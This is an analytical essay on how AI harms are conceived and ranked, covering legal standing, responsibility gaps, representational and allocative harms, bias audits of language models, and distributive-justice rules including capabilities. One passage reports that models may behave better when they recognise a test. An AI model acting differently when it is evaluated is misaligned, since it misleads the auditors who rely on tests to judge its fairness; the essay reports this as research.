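The claimants in these cases could at least say what had happened to them personally, but not all types of AI harm have such a claimant. *Beyond the individual* (2021), by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, distinguishes three types. Individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as a man wrongly prosecuted because of biased facial recognition. Collective harm affects a group of people who share a trait, such as skin colour, and is the sum of the harms to the group's members. Societal harm affects an interest beyond those of individuals and groups. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) gives the examples of damage to the democratic process, the erosion of the rule of law and greater inequality.

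Collective harm can go without a remedy if each person's share is tiny. If a shop's pricing software wrongly charges ten million customers an extra 50 cents, each has a concrete injury, but none will hire a lawyer over it. A class action solves this by combining the claims into one for $5 million (whether small losses can add up to something as bad as one grave loss is a separate moral question). A class action doesn't help if the court does not recognise that kind of loss, because every member of a class needs standing to receive damages.

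Societal harm is harder to bring to court. If lobbyists used a chatbot to send a ministry two million letters from invented citizens, officials might stop reading letters from anybody, and everyone would equally lose a way of being heard. US federal courts usually reject a complaint that a claimant shares equally with the whole public. In *TransUnion*, the majority imagined a factory that illegally pollutes land in Maine. The landowner can sue, but a person in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress passes a law allowing her to.

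Often nobody has broken a law. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* argues that EU rules address technical risks, illegal content and individual harm but miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. The rights test also misses these effects if no one has failed in a duty. The welfare test can count them if someone can measure, for example, how much worse off people are when public debate weakens.

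A third difficulty is risk that has not yet led to any loss. Suppose a developer releases a model that helps hackers, raising a hospital's yearly chance of a crippling attack from 2 to 3 per cent. On the welfare test, the expected harm to patients from such attacks has grown by half. Under *TransUnion*, the patients cannot get damages for the added risk alone, and a 3 per cent chance is probably too low for an injunction.

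If an attack happens, the injured patients have standing but may be unable to prove that the developer caused their injuries. Two of every three attacks at the new rate would have happened anyway, so without further evidence, the chance that the model made the difference in any one case is a third. A court that asks whether the defendant more probably than not caused the loss would reject every claim, although a third of the attacks would not have happened without the model. Waiting to see whether the harm occurs is also a poor policy if money might not repair it or if it might leave nobody to sue.

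### Harms without a defendant

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they can control it and foresee how it will behave. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience can do neither well enough, so it would be unjust to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. His argument is weaker when the makers know they cannot predict the machine, since releasing it may then be a fault. But a gap remains if they tested it as carefully as anyone could ask and it still did something nobody expected.

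Responsibility can also be hard to assign because many people share it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the model's builders, the officials and the judges could each say, with some justification, that the damage depended on the others, but the families could at least hold the tax authority responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third builds a product on it and an employer uses the product. Each can use its contract to pass responsibility along, and Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* warns that individual users may end up with it.

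Several systems can also do harm together even when none is faulty on its own. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs, competing in a simulated market, learned to keep prices high without communicating. Customers would pay more if this happened in real shops, but competition law mostly forbids agreements between sellers, and these sellers would not have agreed on anything.

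The usual reply to Matthias is that the law can assign responsibility without finding anyone to blame. Many countries make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for the injuries it causes, even if the owner was careful and the animal unpredictable. This strict liability gives the victim someone to sue and the owner a reason to take precautions or keep a different animal. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive applies a similar rule to new software products, including AI systems. If a defect in one kills or injures someone or damages property, the manufacturer must pay even if it was not careless. A court may presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the victim would have great difficulty proving one.

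Strict liability fits Perry's view that harm does not require fault. Economists also like it on grounds of total welfare, because a company that pays for the damage its products do will try to prevent whatever is cheap enough to prevent. It closes the compensation part of the gap, but it doesn't supply a person who deserves blame, which some victims want more than money. It also still requires a victim with the right kind of loss, and the EU directive does not treat discrimination, a privacy violation or a purely financial loss as enough by itself. The customers of the pricing programs would get nothing, because the programs have no defect and the loss is only financial.

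### Remedies that need no individual victim

Regulators can act without a victim. In *Österreichische Post*, the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out that a person can complain to a data protection authority without having suffered damage, and that the authority's power to fine does not depend on damage either. The Dutch data protection authority used this power to fine the tax authority over the childcare scandal. Such a fine rests on a conception close to the rights-based one, because it punishes a breach of duty. It can go further than that conception, because some duties, such as keeping proper records, are not owed to any particular person. A regulator that picks its cases by how much the conduct damages the public also uses the total-welfare conception.

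The *TransUnion* majority preferred to leave general enforcement to the government because officials, unlike private claimants and their lawyers, answer to the public. That is a reasonable argument about democracy, but it does little for people whose government has no interest in the matter or no money to pursue it.

Representative actions are a partial answer. Under an EU directive of 2020, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost anything or that the company was negligent. The AI Act is among the laws they can enforce this way. These injunctions, too, depend on a breach of duty. If an organisation wants compensation for consumers, it has to show their losses, so the comparative account of harm applies again.

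The European Court of Human Rights went further in a climate case, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four older Swiss women and an association of more than 2,000 others complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and so exposing them to dangerous heatwaves. The court does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim that anyone may bring on behalf of the public. An individual therefore had to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection (University of Victoria, 2026). None of the four women met these criteria.

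The court let the association bring the case because it was lawfully established, existed to defend people's rights against climate change, and was fit to represent those at risk. The association did not have to show that any of its members would have qualified as a victim. The court then found, for the first time, that a state had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little to limit climate change.

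Sefkow-Werner, in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, observes that the court set a high threshold for individuals and mostly formal conditions for the association. The court has kept to this approach. In October 2025 it let Greenpeace Nordic bring a case against Norway but turned away the individuals who had joined it, as Kınık (2025) reports in *The ECtHR's Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases*. An association can therefore complain of a danger to people who may not complain of it themselves. This looks odd, but it avoids a flood of individual claims without leaving a state free to endanger everyone because it has singled out no one. Harm is still understood as a violation of rights, but here the violation is exposing a whole population to a risk, which the other conceptions of harm would assess by adding up or comparing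 people's prospects.

Nobody yet knows whether the court would treat AI the same way. It tied the rule to special features of climate change, and a link between one government's AI policy and a particular danger would be harder to prove than the effect of greenhouse gases on temperature. Smuha also takes environmental law as a model but asks legislators, rather than judges, to act. She proposes impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information, participation and access to justice that do not depend on individual harm. With such rights, any citizen could ask the ministry how it sorts its letters and challenge the answer in court, without proving that it had ignored her own letter.

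## Which harms do fairness researchers look for?

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning mostly look for differences in how a system treats social groups, such as women or Muslims, so they can start without waiting for an injured person to make a claim. They divide the harms they find into allocative harms, in which a group unfairly misses out on an opportunity or resource, and representational harms, in which a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group.

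### Where the distinction comes from

Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harms in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction to a larger audience that December in a keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo, her example of an allocative harm was a bank whose AI keeps refusing mortgages to women. One of her examples of a representational harm was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. She said that representational harm can occur even when no one withholds a resource.

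*Bias I*, an online guide, reproduces her comparison, in which allocative harms are immediate, easy to count and tied to particular transactions, while representational harms are slow, diffuse, cultural and hard to formalize. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that early fairness research concentrated on allocative harms. But software that produces text or labels pictures usually doesn't hand out loans or jobs, so researchers who looked only for allocative harm would find little wrong with it.

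### Harm without an individual loss

*The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) gives the example of high-achieving pupils in poor areas who receive lower grades because a system takes their schools' averages into account. Each of these pupils is harmed individually, because she should have had a higher grade. By contrast, people who searched Google's images for "CEO" in 2015 saw almost only men, but no particular woman lost a job because of one search. If the pictures did harm, it was by making it seem natural that men run companies, which lowers the standing of all women, including those who never use Google. Katzman and colleagues therefore describe representational harms as "not harms to specific individuals".

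Such a claim would be hard to bring in a US federal court. After *TransUnion*, a claimant needs a concrete injury of her own, and every woman could make the same complaint about the CEO pictures. A man whom Google Photos labelled a gorilla has a more personal grievance, but if only the owner of the photograph saw the label, a judge might compare it to the insulting letter kept in a desk drawer.

A cost-benefit table has a similar problem. An analyst can multiply the number of wrongly refused mortgages by the average loss, but she has no figure for how much the CEO pictures harm any one woman. She also can't easily separate the effect of a search engine from the effects of films, families and the real shortage of female chief executives. If she leaves the row blank, the harm counts as zero in the total.

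Some researchers define representational harm in a way that avoids this. Chien and Danks define it by its psychological effects, such as stress or a changed view of one's own identity. Individuals do lose something on that definition, and surveys or experiments could measure the loss. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, say instead that the harm occurs when a system's output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. They distinguish what a system does from its effects in the world, which is useful because a count of stereotyped sentences measures only what the system does. However, they also hold that entrenchment happens as soon as the system produces the output, and it is hard to see how a sentence that nobody reads could entrench anything.

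### The main kinds and how to measure them

Katzman and colleagues studied image-tagging systems, which attach words to pictures so that people can search their photos or blind users can hear a description. The table gives examples of four problems with such systems. The first three measures are based on those used by Katzman and colleagues, and the fourth is a simple count.

| Problem | Example | One way to measure it |
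|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping: applying an overgeneralised belief about a group | The system tags female doctors as nurses | Compare how accurately it tags men and women as doctors |
| Demeaning: suggesting that a group deserves less respect | It tags a group's traditional wedding clothes as a "costume" | Add such clothes to a picture digitally and see whether the tag appears |
| Erasing: failing to recognise a group or things central to its identity | It has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah | Check the list of available tags for gaps |
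| Denying self-identification: putting people into categories without asking them | It assigns everyone a gender from their appearance | Count how many people it labels this way |

Katzman and colleagues treat the last problem as a harm to individuals that can lead to representational harms. It can also have material effects. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) mentions surveillance and wrongful arrest as examples.

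Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a developer removes all gender tags, the system no longer misgenders anyone, but it describes a suffragette march as people walking down a street. The right choice depends partly on the user. A social media company might reasonably drop the tags, while a blind person who relies on descriptions may lose more from missing information than from an occasional wrong label. So even a developer who cares only about representational harm has to decide which kinds matter most.

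Researchers often test language models, the systems behind chatbots, by comparing the probabilities of words. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) changes the patient's race and sex in a sentence and checks how likely a medical language model then is to supply particular words. Other tests score how positive a text sounds. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) warns that these can miss patronising praise. A remark about how brave disabled people are would score as positive, although Corvi and colleagues count this kind of praise as demeaning.

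### The 2020 survey

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers about bias in software that processes language. It compared the harms that motivated each paper with the harms that its methods addressed. Thirty papers mentioned allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. For stereotyping, the figures were 50 and 58.

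The survey's main criticism was that researchers used the word "bias" without saying what was bad about it, or for whom. In about a third of the papers, researchers had no apparent moral motive and were often concerned only with how well the software performed. Researchers also commonly justified work on stereotypes by imagining their later effects, for instance on the screening of job applicants, without measuring those effects. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state who is harmed and how, and to treat representational harms as bad in their own right.

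### Tests of newer models

In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI gave seven language models about 45,000 prompts on nine subjects, including gender, race, religion and caste. The models included GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4.1, none of them among today's strongest. Some prompts asked openly which of two people should receive authority or resources. Others were less direct, such as a sentence that said a person was considered "pure and sacred" and left a blank for the person's caste. The researchers recorded how often the models refused and how often their answers matched the stereotype.

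| Task | Refusals | Stereotypical choices among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gets authority or resources | 16.1% | 98.0% |
| Completing a sentence about a group | 9.7% | 81.5% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes when a test is obvious and reproduce them when it is not. These figures do not support the first half of that claim, because the models that answered the open questions nearly always chose the stereotype. The figures better support the finding that the result depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotypical choice in 100 per cent of its answers to the first task and only 57 per cent of its answers to the second, so an auditor who used only one test could report either extreme bias or very little.

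The models also refused insults more often than compliments. When filling in blanks about race, they refused 13.6 per cent of negative descriptions and 3.4 per cent of positive ones. This matters because praising the group at the top can support a hierarchy just as much as insulting the group at the bottom. But not every stereotypical answer shows prejudice. Someone who detests the caste system would also write "Brahmin" in the sentence about purity, because that sentence is about whom people considered pure.

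Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) describes audits that contradicted each other about the same models. It also describes earlier work in which models spoke well of African Americans when asked directly but associated their dialect with bad qualities. Audits that change only the name of a group in otherwise identical prompts may therefore make models look fairer than they are in ordinary use.

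In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to actual use by testing eight models on 12 sets of tasks, from medical questions to film recommendations. On a scale where 1 is the fairest, GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental-health tests. Mekky and colleagues conclude that a model's bias in one area doesn't predict its bias in another.

In their own scores for the eight models, fairness on BBQ, a well-known test of stereotypes, has a correlation of about 0.9 with fairness in recruitment but about −0.9 with fairness in classifying human-rights cases. The models that did best on stereotypes therefore tended to do worst on law. With so few models, three of them small and from the same company, both figures may mostly reflect the difference between strong and weak models. Either way, a good result on stereotypes is not enough to show that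 a model will treat people fairly at work or in court.

### Does representational harm cause allocative harm?

Crawford illustrated the link with research by Latanya Sweeney, who found in 2013 that Google searches for names common among Black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looked up an applicant could plausibly see such an advertisement and reject her, but Sweeney did not study hiring decisions.

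Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested whether reducing the stereotypes in a model makes its decisions fairer. They asked three small open models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They then retrained the models to give both answers about the same probability. In Meta's Llama, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

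Next, they trained the original and altered models to predict people's employment, income and creditworthiness from their records. Differences between men and women shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons, so stereotypes inside a model seem to cause some unequal decisions. But many of the improvements were small. Llama predicted an income above $50,000 more often for men than for women, and altering it only reduced the gap from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. On a set of German credit records, the gap in how often Llama rated men and women as good risks rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points. Most of the inequality probably came from the records, which reflect differences in what men and women earn.

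Earlier studies, which Arzaghi and colleagues summarise, also had mixed results. Some found that removing bias from a system's internal associations hardly changed its behaviour, while others found a closer connection between internal bias and behaviour, for example when models summarise texts.

Even when a model scores individual applicants, the difference between groups' average scores can be a poor guide to who gets the job. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, had ten older models rate résumés under names that suggested different races and sexes, then simulated an employer who picks the highest scorers. The difference in average scores, which is the usual measure of bias, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference in how often each group was picked. A measure of how often members of one group outranked members of the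 other had a correlation of 0.86.

Averages can mislead. Suppose every white man scores 70, while four in five Black women score 69 and the rest score 74. Both groups average 70, so an auditor who compares averages finds no bias. But if one man and one woman apply for each job and the higher scorer is hired, the man gets it four times out of five.

All these experiments simulate decisions. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) observed that researchers rarely test whether text written by models causes real-world disparities. There is still little direct evidence from employers or banks.

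### Is representational harm bad in itself?

The weakness of this evidence matters most to people who care about stereotypes only because stereotyping might deprive someone of a job or a loan, and they should rank most representational harms fairly low. When Mekky and colleagues combine their scores, they similarly give recruitment and medicine three times the weight of chatbots, the category that contains their stereotype tests. They acknowledge that these weights are value judgements.

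In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) argues that the ideal of distributing goods equally explains why it is wrong for a bank's software to refuse women mortgages, but not why it is wrong for software to portray a group as inferior. Kong explains the second wrong with relational equality, the ideal of a society in which people treat one another as equals. The gorilla label would have been degrading even if Google had made sure that no Black person was ever poorer because of it.

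Other philosophers argue that an act can be objectionable regardless of its effects. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, draws on Deborah Hellman's view that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, whether or not they notice. *No Harm, Still Foul* argues that using a slur is objectionable because it expresses a bad attitude, even if nobody is hurt. The second argument is harder to apply to software, which may have no attitudes to express, but it could apply to a company that knows about a demeaning label and doesn't bother to remove it.

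Both arguments show at most that somebody has been wronged, which is not the same as being harmed. They are also more convincing for demeaning than for stereotyping. The gorilla label is an insult even if it appears only once. A single picture of a male chief executive insults nobody, so the objection to such pictures depends on how thousands of them affect people's beliefs, and it needs evidence about those beliefs.

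An audit of hiring would miss some of their effects. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) proposes a third category, aspirational harm, for systems that narrow the futures people can imagine for themselves. A girl who has only seen men presented as engineers may never apply to study engineering, even though no admissions system has rejected her.

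## Which rule of fair distribution should rank AI harms, and what should be distributed?

An audit can show that an AI system works worse for women than for men, but not whether a system with a smaller gap would be better. The gap might be smaller only because the second system works worse for men. To choose between them, an assessor needs a rule for comparing distributions. She also has to decide what people should have a fair share of, which might be money, well-being or real freedom.

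### Four rules of distribution

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. A strict egalitarian would look only at the gap between people, but most egalitarians also want people to be better off, and use judgement to balance that aim against equality.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, separates this view from prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Prioritarians care about how badly off a person is, not about how she compares with anyone else. Parfit's analogy is altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived in the valley. If person *i* has well-being *w*ᵢ, prioritarians rank outcomes by the sum

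*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ),

where *g* is a concave function, meaning here that it rises with well-being but ever more slowly. Matthew Adler, an American legal scholar, proposes sums of this kind as an alternative to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Leximin gives the worst off absolute priority. An assessor compares the worst-off people in each outcome and chooses the outcome in which they do best. If they tie, she compares the next worst off, and so on. The rule is a version of John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities that benefit the worst-off group. Parfit notes that Rawls meant the principle for the basic structure of society, and only alongside equal liberty and equality of opportunity. Using it to choose software therefore goes far beyond what he intended.

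Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. According to a review of his book *On Inequality*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt takes this to mean enough for a life that a person could reasonably find satisfying. Some sufficientarians add that once everyone has enough, neither equality nor priority for the worse off matters.

Suppose a health service is choosing among three AI systems that assign appointments to two equally large groups of patients. System P would leave one group with a well-being of 90 and the other with 30. System Q would leave them at 60 and 50, and system R would leave both at 45. As in Parfit's examples, each unit of well-being is an equally large benefit whoever gets it.

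| Rule | P (90, 30) | Q (60, 50) | R (45, 45) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 120 | 110 | 90 | P |
| Prioritarian: sum of square roots | 14.96 | 14.82 | 13.42 | P |
| Prioritarian: sum of natural logarithms | 7.90 | 8.01 | 7.61 | Q |
| Leximin: level of the worse-off group | 30 | 50 | 45 | Q |
| Strict equality: gap between the groups | 60 | 10 | 0 | R |
| Sufficiency, threshold 40: groups below | 1 | 0 | 0 | Q or R |
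| Sufficiency, threshold 25: groups below | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

Replacing P with Q takes 30 units from the better-off group and gives 20 to the worse-off group. With square roots, the loss still counts for slightly more than the gain (1.74 against 1.59). With logarithms, the gain counts for more (0.51 against 0.41), because a small benefit to someone at 30 has three times the weight of the same benefit to someone at 90, compared with about 1.7 times under square roots. No observation could show which function is right. Parfit admits that the prioritarian view leaves the amount of priority to judgement, so an assessor who takes a function from a textbook has made a moral decision, perhaps without realising it.

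Leximin avoids this choice by giving absolute priority to the worst-off group. It would rank a system that left the groups at 51 and 51 above one that left them at 500 and 50.

The sufficientarian result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 40, the assessor must reject P but has no reason to prefer Q to R, although everybody is better off under Q. At 25, even P is acceptable. If some people will fall below the threshold whichever option she chooses, she must also decide whether to count them or add up their shortfalls. At 65, P is better if she counts people, because it leaves only one group below the threshold instead of both, but Q is better if she adds up shortfalls, because its total is 20 units instead of 35.

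The same rules can rank single harms. If one AI system takes ten units of well-being from a person at 90, and another takes eight from a person at 30, the better-off person's loss is worse on the plain sum. Taking square roots of well-being first reverses the order, because the better-off person's loss then counts for 0.54 and the worse-off person's for 0.79. A sufficientarian with a threshold of 25 would ignore the better-off person's loss. A strict egalitarian would have to welcome that loss because it narrows the gap between the two people.

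Prioritarian sums need numbers for well-being, whereas leximin needs only an ordering of who is worse off. Such numbers are hard to get for AI harms. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of a database of AI incidents often rate the severity of the same incident differently. It therefore uses only the order of the severity levels, and ranks types of harm with an index adapted from the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Political and physical harms ranked as the most urgent. But the index measures how far incidents of one type cluster at a few levels of severity, not whether they fall on the rich or the poor, so it applies none of the four rules.

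### The levelling-down objection

R is worse than Q for everyone, since one group falls from 60 to 45 and the other from 50 to 45. Only a strict egalitarian would choose R, but it is a problem for other egalitarians too. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one respect, even when some people lose and nobody gains. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. In one of his examples, egalitarians who regret inequality in people's natural endowments have to say that blinding everyone who can see would be better in one way, although it would not help the blind.

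Moderate egalitarians answer that levelling down is never better overall, because the lost well-being always outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) argues that this reply fails because a moral theory can be implausible in its reasons as well as in its final verdicts. If nothing about R's equality is good, a theory that implies otherwise is mistaken, even if it still ranks Q first.

Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the levelling-down objection. He accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, though he would not blind anyone. Critics who find this absurd often assume that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. Temkin replies with the case of mass murderers who live better than saints, which seems bad even though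 it might not be bad for anyone involved. Parfit takes the example seriously and concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

An egalitarian can also drop the claim that inequality makes outcomes worse, and object only to unjust treatment. Parfit calls this a deontic view. Its supporters can say that we have reason to remove inequality only by helping the worse off, but they may have no objection to inequality that nobody caused, or to inequality between people in different countries.

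Prioritarians avoid the objection entirely, because R gives everyone less well-being than Q and so has a lower sum under any concave function they use. They can still oppose inequality for its effects, such as the power it gives some people over others, and count those effects as losses to the people who suffer them.

### Do fairness constraints level down?

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that research on fair machine learning often levels down in practice. Researchers commonly define fairness as parity, meaning some rate must be the same for every group, and train a model to satisfy it. Mittelstadt and his co-authors object that these researchers rarely measure or report what they would need to justify making anyone worse off.

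Suppose a program that reads medical scans finds 90 per cent of cancers in men and 75 per cent in women. The developer could improve the program for women by collecting more of their scans, which takes time and money. But she could also make the rates equal by having the program flag fewer men, until it finds only 75 per cent of their cancers. It would then miss 15 more cancers for every 100 men who have one. Some healthy men would avoid a false alarm, but no woman would be better off.

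Parity can have odder effects in lending. A regulator might require that the borrowers a bank accepts from each group repay at the same rate. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) summarises proofs that the best policy for a decision-maker under such a constraint can reject people above an upper limit as well as those below a lower one. The bank might turn away one group's most reliable applicants to bring that group's repayment rate down to the other's.

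*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) examines a simple statistical model on three samples of real employment records. It compares models penalised for unfairness during training with Pareto-efficient models, for which nobody could improve one group's results without worsening another's. The penalty can produce inefficient models, so a developer who uses it may pass over a model that would serve one group better without making any other group worse off. The paper does not establish how common this is in systems that people actually use.

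Mittelstadt and his co-authors want developers to level up by guaranteeing every group a minimum rate. If the minimum were 85 per cent of cancers detected, the developer would have to make the program flag more women, which would cause more false alarms among them, but could leave the men's rate alone. The problem with this sufficientarian rule, as with other thresholds, is that the result depends on where the minimum is set. If it were 70 per cent, the program would pass unchanged.

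Another way to prevent levelling down is to keep equality as the aim and add a baseline below which no group may fall, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes. But if the baseline is what each group has now, the rule also blocks much redistribution. A health service already using P could not switch to Q, because the better-off group would drop from 90 to 60. It seems strange for an egalitarian to protect an advantage merely because a group had it when the assessment began.

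*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends fairness measures as tools for examining how real systems inevitably fall short of a theory of justice, not as theories of justice themselves. For example, justice might require that every cancer patient get treatment. Since any program will miss some cancers, a researcher can reasonably ask whether it misses them more often in one group, without believing that equality is all that matters. This is a good answer to the charge that fairness researchers are strict egalitarians by default, but it doesn't address the harm to patients when a program equalizes its miss rates by missing more cancers in one group without helping anyone else.

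Even rules that always select an efficient model can disagree. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares several, including minimax regret, which minimises the largest gap between what any group gets and the best it could have had. In the health service example, the best available levels are 90 for the better-off group and 50 for the worse-off group. P leaves the worse-off group 20 units short of its best, and Q leaves the better-off group 30 short. Minimax regret therefore selects P, while a rule that protects the worst-off group selects Q. The rules are sure to agree only when one system is best for every group, in which case no distribution rule is needed.

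Prioritarianism seems the best of the four rules for ranking harms. A prioritarian never has to welcome a loss, does not ignore losses to people above a threshold, and can let a very large loss to the better off outweigh a small one to the worse off. But she should try several weighting functions and report whether the ranking changes, as it does between P and Q.

### Fair shares of what?

The numbers so far represent well-being, but many assessors use income instead because it is easier to measure. A given sum usually matters more to the poor, so a utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, already has a reason to favour them. Parfit distinguishes this reason from the prioritarian's, which is that even equal gains in well-being matter more when they go to the worse off. An assessor who takes logarithms of income may therefore only be converting money into well-being, without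 giving the worse off any priority.

Income is also an unreliable guide to how people live. A wheelchair user who has to pay for taxis and a ramp can do less with an average salary than a neighbour without those costs. Satisfaction surveys can miss deprivation. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people in long-term deprivation often learn to want little, so they may say they are fairly content. For example, a woman who never expected an interview may not mind that recruitment software rejected her.

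Rawls proposed distributing "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, and suggested comparing what they are able to do and be. He calls the things a person does or is, such as reading or being healthy, "functionings". A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. For example, someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has the capability to eat more.

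London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's account to AI. They write a person's functionings as

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*),

where *x* stands for her resources, *c* for her personal characteristics, *s* for the conditions of her society, and *f* for the way she chooses to use what she has. Her freedom is the set of all the functionings she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses open to her. She can't choose *c* or *s* at the moment of decision, although she may change them over time, for instance by learning to read or by moving house.

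Suppose a government gives every citizen the same AI assistant for claiming benefits. Everyone's resources have grown equally. A fluent reader with a fast connection can finish a claim in ten minutes, but a blind woman cannot if the buttons have no labels for her screen reader to read, and neither can a man in a village without mobile coverage. An assessor who counted only resources would find perfect equality. The formula lets the assessor trace the woman's difficulty to the combination of *x* and *c*, and the man's to *s*. A better design would help the woman, but the man needs a mobile mast or an office he can visit.

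### London and Heidari's two conditions

London and Heidari also use a list by the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capabilities approach alongside Sen. The list has ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Each person is entitled to a minimum level of each.

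An action by a person or an AI system is permissible only if it meets two conditions. Under the threshold condition, it must leave the affected person at least one available way of living that meets all the minimums. Under the life-plan condition, it must not take away the best plans open to her, judged by her own considered values, unless something at least as good remains.

Benefits software violates the threshold condition when it cuts off a claimant who then can't afford food or rent, however much public money this saves. But someone who loses a lot and stays just above every minimum has no complaint under that condition. London and Heidari accept this because they regard the minimums as entitlements, not as a measure of how well a life is going. The life-plan condition covers some of these losses. A company that withdrew a speech program from a disabled lecturer might leave her above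 every minimum and still wrong her, because she could no longer lecture.

Taken literally, the life-plan condition is too strict. The man with the duplicate allowance might have been spending it on flying lessons, the project he cared about most. The agency would then violate the condition by stopping the second payment, even though he had no right to the money. London and Heidari say that people's plans must not restrict the basic entitlements of others, but the formal condition doesn't include that exception. Even if it did, one extra allowance would hardly threaten anyone's entitlements.

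The model is more persuasive about benefits. A voice-controlled speaker lets people play music without picking up a phone. For many users this is a minor convenience that advances none of their plans, and London and Heidari call it a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit improves a central capability or helps someone pursue what she values most. They also note that relying on a useful system makes people vulnerable to its faults. If a man with failing memory depends on an assistant to manage his medicines, an error that would only have annoyed him before he relied on it could put him in hospital.

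### Do capabilities connect rights with welfare?

Capabilities seem to connect the rights-based and aggregate-welfare conceptions of harm. The minimums work much like rights. The threshold condition does not count other people's gains, and London and Heidari cite Nussbaum's view that pushing someone below a minimum violates a human right. Above the minimums, an assessor can ask how much capability a person has gained or lost, as an economist would ask about her well-being.

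The capabilities approach only partly matches rights, however. If payments are unlawfully stopped but resume before the claimant notices, the claimant's rights are violated but they lose no capability. A list of capabilities also doesn't specify who has a duty to protect them, and a drought can push a family below a minimum just as faulty software can. The approach deals better with demeaning labels, because Nussbaum's idea of affiliation includes being able to live as someone others recognise as their equal in worth. The gorilla label in Google Photos could damage that capability even if nobody lost a job because of it.

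The comparison with welfare works less well, because London and Heidari reject a single scale. They think using one wrongly assumes that any part of a person's life can be traded against any other. They therefore rank one way of living above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose one system would leave a woman with 70 for health and 40 for political participation, while another would leave her with 60 for each. Neither outcome ranks above the other. With equal weights, the second system would score higher, at 120 to 110. If health counted three times as much as participation, the first would score higher, at 250 to 240. Refusing to set weights is principled, but an agency that can prevent only one of two harms still has to choose between them.

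The two conditions also compare only one person's options before and after an action. To rank harms to different people, an assessor must apply the four rules to capabilities instead of well-being and decide whether small complaints can together outweigh a grave one.

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether the list of capabilities should be fixed. Nussbaum thinks every country should guarantee all ten capabilities on her list, though countries may specify them differently, and that plenty of one capability cannot make up for a shortage of another. Sen declines to fix a list and wants the public to choose and weigh capabilities through open discussion, according to the purpose at hand. A fixed list protects minorities whose views would not prevail in that discussion. But Sen's approach makes it easier to respond to new technology. For instance, the public could decide that being able to reach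 a human official is a basic capability.

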